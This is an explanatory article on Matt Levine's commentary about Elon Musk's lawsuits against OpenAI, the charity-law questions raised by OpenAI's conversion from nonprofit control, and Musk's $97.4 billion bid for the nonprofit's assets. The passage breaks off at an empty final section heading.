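# Matt Levine on Elon Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI and his $97.4 billion bid

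## Who Matt Levine is and why OpenAI had to put a price on its nonprofit

Matt Levine is an American columnist who writes Money Stuff, a weekday newsletter on finance and corporate law for Bloomberg Opinion. He often writes about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and its dispute with Elon Musk. Musk helped found OpenAI as a charity in 2015, gave it money, and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued it and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable mission. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI wanted to free its business from the nonprofit's control, but under charity law it could do so only by paying for what the nonprofit gave up, and Levine reads Musk's offer as suggesting a price.

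Levine was a mergers lawyer at Wachtell Lipton and then a banker at Goldman Sachs, where he worked on equity derivatives, contracts whose payoff depends on the price of shares. He joined Bloomberg in 2013, according to the International Bar Association's *Speaker details*, and his newsletter has hundreds of thousands of readers, according to *Matt Levine* (Olunkwa, 2026). His legal and banking experience suited him to writing about OpenAI. Its investors held claims on future profits with formulas attached, which is roughly what a derivatives banker prices, and mergers lawyers work on who controls a company and on what terms they can give up that control. Both of his former employers also worked for OpenAI. Goldman advised it on its restructuring, and Levine mentioned his time there when he wrote about it. A Wachtell lawyer co-signed OpenAI's defence of the plan to California's attorney general.

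The main events, in order:

- 2015: OpenAI starts as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware.
- February 2018: Musk leaves the nonprofit's board.
- March 2019: OpenAI creates a business that can take investors' money, with a cap on their returns.
- November 2023: the board dismisses Altman and takes him back within days.
- 2024: Musk sues OpenAI, drops the suit, and sues again in federal court.
- October 2024: OpenAI raises $6.6 billion on the promise of a new structure within two years.
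- December 2024: OpenAI publishes its plan for the conversion.
- February 2025: Musk's group bids $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets.
- May 2025: OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control after all.
- October 2025: the restructuring closes, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.
- May 2026: a jury rejects Musk's suit, as Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported.

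### A charity in control of a business

In its first years, OpenAI was a research lab with no products or revenue. It was funded by donations. According to OpenAI (2024), these came to $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. By 2019 it estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors were not going to give that much, so OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit and sold interests in the company.

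OpenAI (2019) announced the new company as a "capped-profit" and described its terms. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial interest in the company, and only those without one could vote on decisions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict, including payouts.

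Investors bought capped-profit interests, which were claims on OpenAI's profits up to a fixed multiple of the money they put in. The multiple was 100 for the first round, and OpenAI expected to set it lower for later rounds. Someone who invested $10 million in 2019 could therefore receive at most $1 billion. The nonprofit held the residual interest, a claim on anything left after the investors and employees had reached their caps.

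The nonprofit had also moved some of its own assets into the company in 2019. In return, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it received a capped stake, on top of the residual interest, at a value set by an independent appraiser. OpenAI had thus already sold charitable property to its own subsidiary once. A low appraisal would have done limited harm then, since the nonprofit kept control and the right to everything above the caps.

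Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, reduced all this to a "dumb simple model": a nonprofit in control, a company that employs the staff and sells the product, and investors with various claims on the company's cash. He had taken this model to its logical conclusion in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison reposted, Levine imagined the board paying the investors their capped return, saying "bye", and going back to running OpenAI for humanity. In his scenario, the investors wail but have no legal recourse, because they had accepted those terms.

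The residual interest is hard to value. In Money Stuff's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), Levine used figures from the *Wall Street Journal* to lay out the "waterfall", the order in which OpenAI's profits would go to its claimants. Microsoft, which had invested $13.75 billion, would get none of the first $194 million. It would get 75% of the next $17.3 billion, and early investors and employees would share the other 25%. After that, Microsoft would get 49%, employees 41%, other investors 8% and the nonprofit 2%, until Microsoft reached its cap. All further profits would go to the nonprofit. Levine did not know the cap, so for illustration he assumed it was ten times Microsoft's investment, or $137.5 billion, which Microsoft would receive once total profits reached about $272 billion. The Microsoft column below gives his results, and the last column applies the same percentages to the nonprofit.

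| OpenAI's total lifetime profits | Microsoft receives | The nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $7.35 billion (73.5%) | nothing |
| $157 billion | $81.3 billion (51.8%) | $2.8 billion (1.8%) |
| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion (13.75%) | about $733 billion (73%) |

So the nonprofit owned almost nothing of OpenAI unless the company became spectacularly successful, in which case it owned most of it. Its share also depends on Microsoft's profit cap, which is unknown. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in November 2024 that the cap was 100 times Microsoft's investment. Levine thought a cap of $1.4 trillion was unlikely, but if Chan Loui was right, the nonprofit would get all the remaining profit only after OpenAI had made about $2.8 trillion.

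This put OpenAI's bankers in an odd position, because they also had to settle how much ordinary stock Microsoft would get for its claim. Microsoft's percentage shrinks as profits grow, so Levine expected Goldman to argue on OpenAI's behalf that profits would be astronomical. But higher forecast profits also make the nonprofit's claim worth more.

### The pitch to investors

OpenAI was open about all this with potential investors. It told them in its investment documents that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and added that it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

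Levine loved this approach. In Money Stuff's *Gold Is Worth More in New York* (2025), he recalled naming it "business negging", after the slang for a put-down meant to make the other person want your approval. He thought it worked because investors shy away from anyone who seems desperate for their money, and nobody had ever seemed less desperate than OpenAI. Altman took the same approach in a 2019 interview quoted in Levine's *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (2025). Asked how the company would earn anything, he said he had no idea, but that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system. Levine shortened this to "We will create God and then ask it for money" in *OpenAI Will Own Some Users (Correct)* (2025).

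But Levine added that OpenAI really was desperate for money. He professed some disappointment that the pitch had stopped working, especially on SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, whose founder he would have expected to find it irresistible.

### Why OpenAI wanted the conversion

OpenAI's models had become too expensive for its existing structure to fund. GPT-3, from 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from two years earlier, according to OpenAI's lawyers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the company projected revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024 but still expected to lose about $5 billion. In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares.

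OpenAI's lawyers later told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because of the company's structure. The lawyers were asking a regulator to accept a restructuring, so their claim deserves some skepticism. But the terms of the October 2024 round also suggest that investors cared about the structure. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not changed its structure within two years. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that OpenAI would have to return the full sum plus 9% interest.

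Levine noticed that the conversion combined two changes that OpenAI could have made separately. It could have become a for-profit company and kept the waterfall, with Microsoft still collecting one share of the profits up to a set amount and a different share up to the next. He thought this would be messy, because anyone buying new stock would first have to work out what Microsoft's strange claim was worth. He thought it would be better to negotiate a value for the claim once and swap it for stock.

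Under the December 2024 plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It would run and control OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Chan Loui considered the public purpose a poor replacement for the nonprofit's control because she saw it as an aspiration, whereas the nonprofit's duty to its mission is legally binding.

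### What charity law required

Removing the caps would end the nonprofit's residual interest, and making the company independent would end its control. An ordinary company's owners can give away their property, but a charity has no owners in that sense. Its directors must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and Transformer explained that a private buyer who wants those assets has to pay full market value. In *Elon Musk’s lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI’s problems* (Hetzner, 2024), Robert Weissman, president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, says that whoever converts a charity's business must pay into the charitable sector as much as they take out.

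The rule protects people who dealt with OpenAI because they understood it to be a charity. Donors gave it money, the public gave it a tax exemption, and, as Wiblin argued, talented researchers joined who might have stayed away from an ordinary company. If the business could take the assets without paying for them, OpenAI would have used the promises of a charity to start a company at low cost.

The usual measure is fair market value, the price an asset would fetch between a willing buyer and a willing seller acting independently. OpenAI's accounts did not show this value. The nonprofit reported net assets of $21 million for 2023, while investors valued its for-profit subsidiary at $157 billion. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, promised that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake" in the for-profit.

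Legal experts disagree about whether a "stake" includes control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, told Transformer that nobody had a legal duty to pay the nonprofit separately for control, on top of its share of the company's value. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, said the nonprofit must be compensated for everything of value it loses, including control. Their position fits the fair-value rule better. Investors had made the change a condition of their money, and a lawyer who had advised another AI company on fundraising said that removing the nonprofit's control would make OpenAI considerably more valuable to them. A seller dealing independently would charge for giving up control if doing so made the company worth that much more to investors. Chan Loui also doubted that money could make up for the loss, because the nonprofit was important for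 its position inside a company that was building the technology.

A charity has no shareholders to complain when its directors sell too cheaply, and so the job of complaining falls largely to state officials. OpenAI had two of them to satisfy. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had authority because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. She represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as Delaware News (2025) put it, and she opened a review on October 9, 2024. In late December she told the federal court hearing Musk's suit about it. Her brief, which Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* summarised, set out what she would examine:

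- whether the assets would lose their charitable purpose,
- whether the new company would keep to that purpose,
- whether the directors were doing their duty,
- whether the deal passed Delaware's "entire fairness" test, a strict standard for deals with insiders that covers both the price and the way they reached it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could claim a role because OpenAI has its headquarters and most of its assets in the state. He could sue if the directors failed to protect the nonprofit's interests. In a letter urging him to investigate, Public Citizen pointed to a harsher remedy, an action to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. Obsolete reported that either official could have voided the conversion and that experts considered fair compensation the key question. It was less clear whether they would use such powers against a company this large.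 Horwitz warned that "the law has a way of getting weak" with $150 billion at stake.

In February 2025 Levine wrote that OpenAI would "essentially have to sell its assets to itself". The nonprofit had to give up its control and its residual interest to satisfy investors, and charity law required it to get fair value in return. The natural payment was shares in the newly independent company, and Levine could see arguments for quite different amounts. The nonprofit might deserve more than half because it controlled the business, or a good deal less because the company had promised most of its foreseeable profits to outsiders. Normally the two sides would negotiate, but the board that had to get a good price for the nonprofit also controlled the company on the other side of the deal, and one of its members was Altman, the company's chief executive.

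## The 2024 lawsuit: can a donor hold a charity to its mission?

Musk first sued OpenAI on February 29, 2024, in San Francisco Superior Court. He objected to the business OpenAI already ran, in which it kept its best model secret and licensed its technology to Microsoft. He was not yet objecting to a sale of the nonprofit's assets, because OpenAI did not publish its plan for the conversion until ten months later. Levine thought Musk had good reason to be angry but expected him to lose, because donors generally cannot sue a charity for straying from its mission and Musk had no signed contract that might have let him.

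### What Musk claimed and asked for

In his *Complaint* (2024), Musk alleged that he, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015. Under the alleged agreement, OpenAI would be a nonprofit, develop AGI for the benefit of humanity, and publish its technology unless safety required otherwise. No document had that title, and Musk pieced the agreement together from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and from emails, mainly a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed a lab whose technology a foundation would own and use "for the good of the world". Musk had replied, "Agree on all." He said he had kept his side of the agreement by giving more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020, paying the rent on OpenAI's first office, and helping to recruit scientists.

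Musk dated the breach to 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and kept its design secret, although it had published papers describing its earlier models. Microsoft's exclusive licence, from 2020, covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. Musk argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. He asked a court to decide because he did not expect the board to agree. He believed that Altman had picked its new members with Microsoft's approval after returning to OpenAI in November 2023.

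His evidence for this was thin. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and Microsoft's own researchers had called it an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. That might satisfy Musk's definition of AGI, a machine with human-like intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. But exam results did not show that GPT-4 could outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's definition required.

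Musk asked the court for:

- an order that OpenAI keep making its research and technology public,
- a ban on using the nonprofit's assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft or any other particular person or company,
- a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI and outside Microsoft's licence,
- repayment of money the defendants had received through the alleged misconduct, an account of how they had used donations, and damages, which he promised to give to charity.

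### Who can enforce a charity's mission

Levine wrote about the suit in Money Stuff on March 1 and discussed it four days later on Bloomberg's podcast *Elon, Inc.*, in the episode *Sam Altman v. Elon Musk v. Delaware* (2024). The host, Max Chafkin, asked whether a donor can sue a nonprofit for not being good enough to humanity. "Not really," Levine said. State attorneys general normally enforce a charity's mission. If donors could sue, he said, people who had given $100 would do so all the time because the charity had not done what they wanted.

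Specialists in nonprofit law agree with him. Dana Brakman Reiser, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, wrote that Musk's claim might be right but that he was "surely the wrong person to bring it". When a charity's directors neglect their duties, typically only its other directors and the state attorney general have standing, the right to bring a claim in court. Donors can't sue unless the written terms of the gift reserve that right. She defended the rule because without it, opponents could wear down a controversial charity in court, good directors would be harder to find, and competitors could use lawsuits to extract value from a charity. Her point about competitors fits Musk, who had his own for-profit AI company, xAI.

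Other lawyers said much the same. Brian Quinn, who teaches corporate law at Boston College, told Fortune (2024) that such cases all fail: "Once the money is handed over, that's it." Shortly before the 2026 trial, Sam Brunson, a nonprofit law professor at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that donors generally cannot sue over a charity's change of course.

In the later federal suit, Musk's lawyers did cite some law to support him. Their *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies* relied on a California statute about breaches of a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use assets only for the charitable purpose they were given for. It also cited a 2005 case in which a research foundation sued UCLA's foundation for specific performance, a court order to carry out an obligation. But a donor who sues over the terms of a particular gift is asking for much less than Musk was. According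 to Brakman Reiser, even a donor with a contractual right to sue cannot use it to challenge whether a charity follows its overall mission.

The rule's weakness is that attorneys general might not act. Roberto Tallarita (2024), a corporate governance scholar, described them as too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. Brakman Reiser doubted that even an attorney general with grave concerns would accept the cost and political trouble of suing OpenAI's leaders. But in *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, a March 2025 interview, Chan Loui explained that a judge who thought the attorney general was holding back for political reasons could appoint a "special interest party" to represent the public.

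The economist Luigi Zingales (2024) thought Musk was right to sue but agreed with Levine about who could bring such a case. He suggested that the suit might be "just a stunt to force the California attorney general" to take it up. If so, Musk could lose in court and still get what he wanted. Delaware's attorney general did later open a review, but it concerned the conversion, which OpenAI had not yet proposed when Musk sued.

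Tallarita wanted AI companies to give outsiders both the power to enforce a mission and a strong incentive to do so. Musk had a strong incentive and the money to sue. But much of his incentive came from competing with OpenAI, and open publication would have given its technology to xAI along with everyone else. He might have pushed hard for the parts of the mission that helped his own company and ignored the rest. Levine was right about the law, but the law protects a charity's mission poorly when officials do nothing, and it is risky to rely on a competitor to enforce the mission instead.

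### The missing contract

Levine thought Musk had pleaded breach of contract because he could not sue simply as a donor. He found the claim "very strange", since nobody had signed a contract, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat a 2015 email as one. The next day, OpenAI's lawyers also told the court, in *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation* (2024), that the Founding Agreement was a fiction and that OpenAI had no agreement of any kind with Musk.

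People can make a contract by email, so the lack of a signature did not by itself rule one out. The contents of Altman's email were a larger problem. In his podcast *Elon Musk Vs. OpenAI*, Patrick Boyle (2024) pointed out that the exchange did not mention money, and that one of the points Musk agreed to was a suggestion that he come by about once a month to talk to the staff. The email was also sent more than five months before the nonprofit existed, so the nonprofit could hardly have agreed to anything in it at the time. Musk answered that OpenAI's leaders had reaffirmed the agreement many times since.

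The certificate of incorporation was more formal but helped Musk's case just as little. Musk had not signed it, and it promised only that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who had advised OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, said the supposed contract had "a hole you can drive a truck through", according to Fortune's *The legal premise of Elon Musk’s OpenAI lawsuit is weak* (2024). Tallarita said the board gets to decide when the public purpose is "applicable". Anupam Chander, a Georgetown law professor writing alongside Brakman Reiser, added that OpenAI could point to the millions of people using ChatGPT for free as evidence of public benefit.

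Even a clear, signed agreement might have failed. Boyle quoted Ann Lipton, a law professor at Tulane University, who argued that Delaware law would treat a private contract dictating OpenAI's governance as an illegal intrusion on the board's authority. In practice, Tallarita argued, a contract could forbid specific transactions, such as licensing technology to a for-profit company, but could not settle in advance whom to hire as chief executive or how to balance safety against revenue. These objections are stronger than Levine's because Musk could not have avoided them by getting Altman's signature in 2015.

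Levine's short answer on the podcast also left out two claims that did not depend on a contract. One was promissory estoppel, under which a court can enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and breaking it would be unjust. Musk said he had donated because OpenAI promised to stay nonprofit and open. The same vague wording was also a problem for this claim. The claim was weaker still because, by his own account, Musk gave another $3.48 million in 2019, the year OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary.

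Musk's other claim was that OpenAI owed him a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty, to use his gifts for their intended purpose, and he cited a California statute on charitable donations. But elsewhere in the complaint he insisted that the board's only fiduciary duty was to humanity, and Boyle joked that Musk might qualify as a subset of it. The claim also faced the standing problem that Levine started with. So Levine's conclusion holds for these claims too, though he skipped some of the steps.

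### Why Levine sympathised with Musk

Chafkin asked Levine where the case ranked among Musk's dubious lawsuits. "I'm sympathetic to this one," he said. Musk had given tens of millions of dollars to a nonprofit that was now an $86 billion startup selling products through Microsoft, and Levine thought it very reasonable for him to ask how that had happened. He meant this as a personal matter but still considered the legal theory dubious.

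Zingales made a broader case for the same grievance. He imagined Musk giving a charity a $50 million building for a free school for orphans, and the charity using it to open an expensive for-profit child-care centre. Zingales wrote that nobody would dispute that Musk had been wronged, and that the only difference with OpenAI was that binding terms are much harder to write for a future technology than for a school. If insiders can divert gifts this way, people will give less.

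Zingales, like Musk, also worried about taxes. According to Musk, a donor gets back about 50 cents of every dollar in lower taxes. If founders could develop a technology with donations and then move it into a company, he argued, investors would fund startups as charities first, at half the cost. This works only for donors who end up with a share of the company, and Musk had no financial interest in OpenAI's for-profit arm. Zingales's version is more convincing because it does not depend on donors profiting. Founders would benefit from cheap early funding, and the public would pay for part of it.

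Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called Musk's account of the facts "largely accurate" in the newsletter post *Breaking news* and thought Musk had not got what he paid for. He left open whether the legal theory would work.

OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too. On March 5 it published old emails from him, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fires Back at Musk Allegations With Trove of Emails* (2024) said they showed that he backed the plan. OpenAI said that in 2017 he had asked for majority ownership, control of the board and the job of chief executive. In a 2018 email, he suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow". OpenAI chose which emails to release, but they are hard to reconcile with the complaint, which presented Musk as the founder who held out for a nonprofit.

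Levine also doubted Musk's sincerity. According to Boyle, he observed that Musk was pursuing AI profits for investors at his own companies. On the podcast, Levine said that at any time except the previous week, Musk would have told you that for-profit startups do more good than nonprofits. Dana Hull, who covers Musk for Bloomberg, had little sympathy for Musk for that reason. But Levine thought it was fair to ask how a charity's work became the property of a company worth $86 billion, even if Musk was the one asking.

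### Discovery, leverage and the forecast

Levine saw a strategic reason for Musk to sue even with a weak case. If the suit reached discovery, the stage at which a court makes each side hand over documents, Musk could learn about OpenAI's inner workings, which would be very useful to someone building a competitor. Musk seemed to be looking forward to it. *Sam Altman is ‘perverting’ OpenAI’s mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit* (Chan, Beaty and O'Brien, 2024) reported that he replied "Yes" when the investor Chamath Palihapitiya posted that "the discovery will be epic". OpenAI's lawyers warned the court that Musk would use the suit to seek the company's proprietary records. But he would get them only if the case survived OpenAI's first attempts to have it dismissed, and Levine thought it probably would not.

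Levine also said OpenAI's nonprofit form gave Musk "leverage to mess with" Altman. An ordinary startup has no charitable mission that a former backer could accuse it of betraying. Levine thought neither man was comfortable with nonprofits and everyone involved really wanted a for-profit business. Shirin Ghaffary, a Bloomberg technology reporter, objected that the nonprofit mission had helped OpenAI recruit researchers. Levine replied that high pay had also been very important, including stock options, which a nonprofit cannot really offer.

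Levine predicted that Musk would lose "fairly early on", without winning any substantive relief, for basic reasons such as the missing contract and the lack of standing. He did not expect a settlement. Most people settle because lawsuits are unpleasant and expensive, he said, but Musk finds them "extremely fun" and has a lot of money.

Levine was right about the relief but not about the timing. After Musk dropped the San Francisco suit, his federal suit lasted until May 2026, when a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Levine's reasons had not included a missed deadline.

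On the podcast, Levine talked about leverage and discovery, and did not present the suit as a way to force a price for the nonprofit's assets. In March 2024, OpenAI had no plan to sell those assets. Musk also wanted to stop private parties from profiting from the nonprofit's property at all, whatever they paid for it. In February 2025, Obsolete distinguished Musk's litigation, which by then aimed to block the conversion, from his bid, which could make the conversion more expensive.

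## The $97.4 billion bid: what must a nonprofit's board do with a high offer?

On February 10, 2025, less than two months after OpenAI published its plan for the conversion, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit planned to give up. OpenAI's board could refuse the offer, and did, but it still planned to transfer those assets to OpenAI's own for-profit company, apparently for much less. Levine thought the bid made that lower price hard to defend.

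### What Musk's group offered

Marc Toberoff (2025), Musk's lawyer, sent the board a letter of intent on behalf of Musk's company xAI and several investment firms, including Baron Capital, Valor and Atreides. Ghaffary and Metz (2025), in *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*, also named Joe Lonsdale's firm 8VC and the entertainment executive Ari Emanuel, who took part through his investment fund. The group wanted to buy "all assets" of the nonprofit and expected to pay entirely in cash. The offer would expire on May 10.

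The bidders were trying to buy what the nonprofit owned, not the nonprofit itself. Horwitz, the UCLA law professor, explained in *Elon Musk’s OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty* (Goldman, 2025) that only another nonprofit can own a nonprofit, but that a nonprofit can sell what it owns. According to Siegler's *Elon Musk Shoves Another Chaos Wrench in OpenAI's Gears*, Emanuel said the charity would receive the $97.4 billion and the investors would get its "majority share (call it 51%)" of the business. The 51% was a loose description, because the nonprofit held control and a residual interest rather than a fixed percentage of the shares.

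The letter committed the buyers to very little. Toberoff based the price on a "limited review" of OpenAI's finances and assumed that the nonprofit had complete control of the for-profit companies, as OpenAI had publicly stated. The final price would depend on negotiation and on an inspection of OpenAI's books, forecasts and management, and the buyers alone would decide whether they were satisfied. The group pledged to match or exceed any competing offer, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Swiftly Rebuffs Musk's Surprise $97.4 Billion Buyout Attempt* (2025), but the letter contained no such promise.

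Altman answered on X, which Musk had bought when it was called Twitter. He wrote "no thank you" and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth of Musk's figure. Musk called him a "swindler". In 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, an interview recorded the next day, Chan Loui said that Altman's reply was a mistake, because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board and Altman ran the company on the other side of the planned deal.

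### A question Twitter's board did not have

Levine first wrote about the bid on February 11, in *Sure Elon Musk Might Buy OpenAI* (2025). He began with Musk's 2022 offer of about $44 billion for Twitter. Twitter's directors and their bankers discussed "exactly one question", whether the offer was more than Twitter was worth on its own or in a competing deal. They accepted because they concluded that shareholders would not do better. Many of Twitter's employees and users were unhappy, but this did not affect the answer.

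A charity's board has no shareholders, so Levine asked whether OpenAI's directors had to get the highest price or could consider other things. He wrote, "Man: I do not know!" He thought it very unlikely that any nonprofit board had faced the problem before. Nonprofits do not usually get hostile takeover offers, and surely their boards have no duty to maximise their valuation.

The question was hard to dismiss because OpenAI's own plan required the nonprofit to receive fair value for what it gave up. Levine wondered whether this protection could oblige the nonprofit to sell to the highest bidder, however unsavoury. Ingram's *Does Elon Musk want to buy OpenAI?* quotes him imagining a higher bid from the Chinese Communist Party, and a $150 billion bid from a robot that wears a fake mustache and promises not to enslave humanity. Levine doubted that Musk wanted to buy OpenAI and thought he was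 more likely trying to drive up the price of the nonprofit's stake. Levine still admired the move as "top-tier M&A trolling" (M&A stands for mergers and acquisitions).

### "In play"

Two days later, in his Money Stuff column *Gold Is Worth More in New York*, Levine explained how the bid could work even if the board was free to refuse it. He wrote that the conversion "arguably puts OpenAI in play". Bankers say a company is "in play" when it has decided to sell itself and so can expect rival bids. Levine wrote that, in the usual understanding, a company can always reject an offer and stay independent, but once it decides to sell, it owes its shareholders the highest bid.

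The second half of that rule is the Revlon duty, named after a 1986 Delaware case about the takeover of the cosmetics company Revlon. If a company's directors have agreed to sell it for $50 a share in cash and a second buyer offers $55 on the same terms, they can't choose the first buyer just because they prefer its plans for the business.

Levine added in a footnote that neither half of the rule is quite accurate. Directors who never meant to sell can still feel obliged to take a high bid, as Twitter's did, if the company would be worth less on its own. And the Revlon duty is "complicated" when the buyer pays in stock, which is how OpenAI intended to pay the nonprofit. Levine also doubted that the rule quite applied to a nonprofit.

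His argument still holds despite these caveats because it depends only on a weaker rule. If the nonprofit is going to sell its valuable asset, he wrote, it should not take less than fair value, and "fair value is set by the market". The board could therefore turn Musk away and still have trouble persuading an attorney general that the same assets were worth a third of Musk's offer. Toberoff made the same argument in a public statement quoted by Ingram, saying the value could not come from "insiders negotiating on both sides of the same table". A month before the bid, Musk had called for an auction of the nonprofit's stake, and Siegler had pointed out at the time that this would let Musk bid himself.

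Levine also wrote that you generally can't make a hostile bid for a nonprofit's assets. In another footnote, he acknowledged an exception that several readers had pointed out. Many hospitals are nonprofits, they sometimes convert or sell to for-profit companies, and outsiders can bid for them. The correction helps his case, because it makes OpenAI's situation less novel than he had thought. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, and that attorneys general made them set up grant-making foundations in return. She suspected that OpenAI was copying this model. But those foundations had to keep working on health, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit would move from AGI to health care, education and science.

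### How much of OpenAI was worth $97.4 billion?

Before the bid, press reports had suggested much lower figures for the nonprofit's stake. Obsolete cited an October 2024 report in *The Information* that the nonprofit would get at least 25% of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion, and a late January report in the *Financial Times* that it might get only about $30 billion. The second figure was lower even though OpenAI's valuation was rising quickly. SoftBank was discussing a $40 billion investment that would value the company at up to $300 billion. At $300 billion, a $30 billion stake would be only 10% of the company.

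The table shows the value of a 25% stake at each reported valuation and the share of the company the nonprofit would have needed to match Musk's offer.

| Valuation of OpenAI | Value of a 25% stake | Share needed to match $97.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $37.5 billion | 65% |
| $157 billion (October 2024 round) | $39 billion | 62% |
| $260 billion (SoftBank talks, lower figure) | $65 billion | 37% |
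| $300 billion (SoftBank talks, higher figure) | $75 billion | 32% |

The two SoftBank figures differ by the $40 billion that it might invest, so the lower one is probably the company's value before the investment. New shares would dilute existing stakes, which is why 37% of the company before the investment is worth the same as 32% after it.

Matching Musk's bid would have meant giving the nonprofit most of the company at the older valuation, but about a third at $300 billion, or $22.4 billion more in stock than a 25% stake. A bigger stake for the nonprofit could still dilute current and future investors, as Ghaffary and Metz explained. But the higher OpenAI's valuation went, the less extravagant Musk's bid looked. Chan Loui thought $97.4 billion might be a good price at the older valuation but wasn't sure it was high enough at $260 billion.

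These comparisons treat a dollar of cash as equal to a dollar of OpenAI shares, but OpenAI was a private company, so its shares would be hard to sell. A foundation can't make grants with shares it can't sell. Chan Loui therefore wanted the nonprofit to receive enough liquid assets to operate. But a foundation that takes cash gives up any later gains in the shares. If OpenAI's valuation had doubled from $300 billion, an undiluted 25% stake would have been worth $150 billion, while Musk's cash, before any investment returns, would still have been $97.4 billion.

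The comparison also leaves out control. Musk's group was bidding for control of the business, while OpenAI's plan would give the nonprofit a stake without control. Obsolete estimated the value of control from control premiums, the extra that buyers pay above the value of a company's shares to control it. These premiums typically run from 20% to 30% and can reach 70%. For a $300 billion company, that would be $60 billion to $210 billion. If the nonprofit also deserved a 25% stake for its claim on profits, the total would be at least $135 billion, and Musk's offer would be too low.

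That estimate may count some of the value twice. Investors wanted a company free of the nonprofit, and the $300 billion valuation some were discussing probably already included the value of that freedom. Other experts doubted that anyone could price control. Michael Dorff, who runs a business law institute at UCLA, told Obsolete that if AGI arrived within five years, it could be worth "almost infinite amounts of money". The advocacy group Encode argued that the nonprofit should not sell control at any price. Even without AGI, the valuation was very uncertain. Angela Lee, a professor at Columbia Business School whom Ingram cited, guessed that different methods could give answers that differed by a factor of three to five. With estimates that far apart, an actual offer was useful, if imperfect, evidence.

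### Why either answer helped xAI

On February 12, Musk's lawyers told the court hearing his federal suit that he would withdraw the bid if the board halted the conversion and took "the 'for sale' sign off its assets". Otherwise, they wrote, the charity must receive what an arm's-length buyer would pay, according to Zawya's *Musk will pull OpenAI bid if ChatGPT maker remains a non-profit* (2025).

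Levine's response was "Sure!" If OpenAI stayed under the nonprofit, it would not be selling anything, and Musk would have little leverage to buy it. But Levine also saw a "fairly obvious" commercial motive. Musk's company, xAI, was younger and smaller than OpenAI, and both needed to raise a lot of money. Investors wanted ordinary shares, which xAI could sell them and OpenAI could not until it converted. If OpenAI kept its structure to fend off Musk, it would find it much harder to compete with xAI for money.

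The other choice also helped xAI, so Musk could gain either way without buying anything. If OpenAI went ahead, the bid could force it to give the nonprofit more, which, according to Obsolete, would reduce what OpenAI could offer future investors by the same amount.

How much he would gain is less clear. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Does Elon Musk Actually Want To Buy OpenAI?*, suggested that the sum might be large enough to make the conversion impossible. That would probably be true if OpenAI had to pay in cash, since $97.4 billion was more than twice what it hoped to raise from SoftBank. The argument is weaker if OpenAI could pay in stock, because at a $300 billion valuation the nonprofit's share would rise only from 25% to about 32%. Halting the conversion looked more damaging. OpenAI's October investors could ask for their $6.6 billion back, and new investors might stay away. Levine half hoped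 the new investors would fund it anyway. He wanted OpenAI to promise Musk it would stay a nonprofit, then go back to SoftBank and ask for the $40 billion "in the spirit of a donation".

### The board's reasons for refusing

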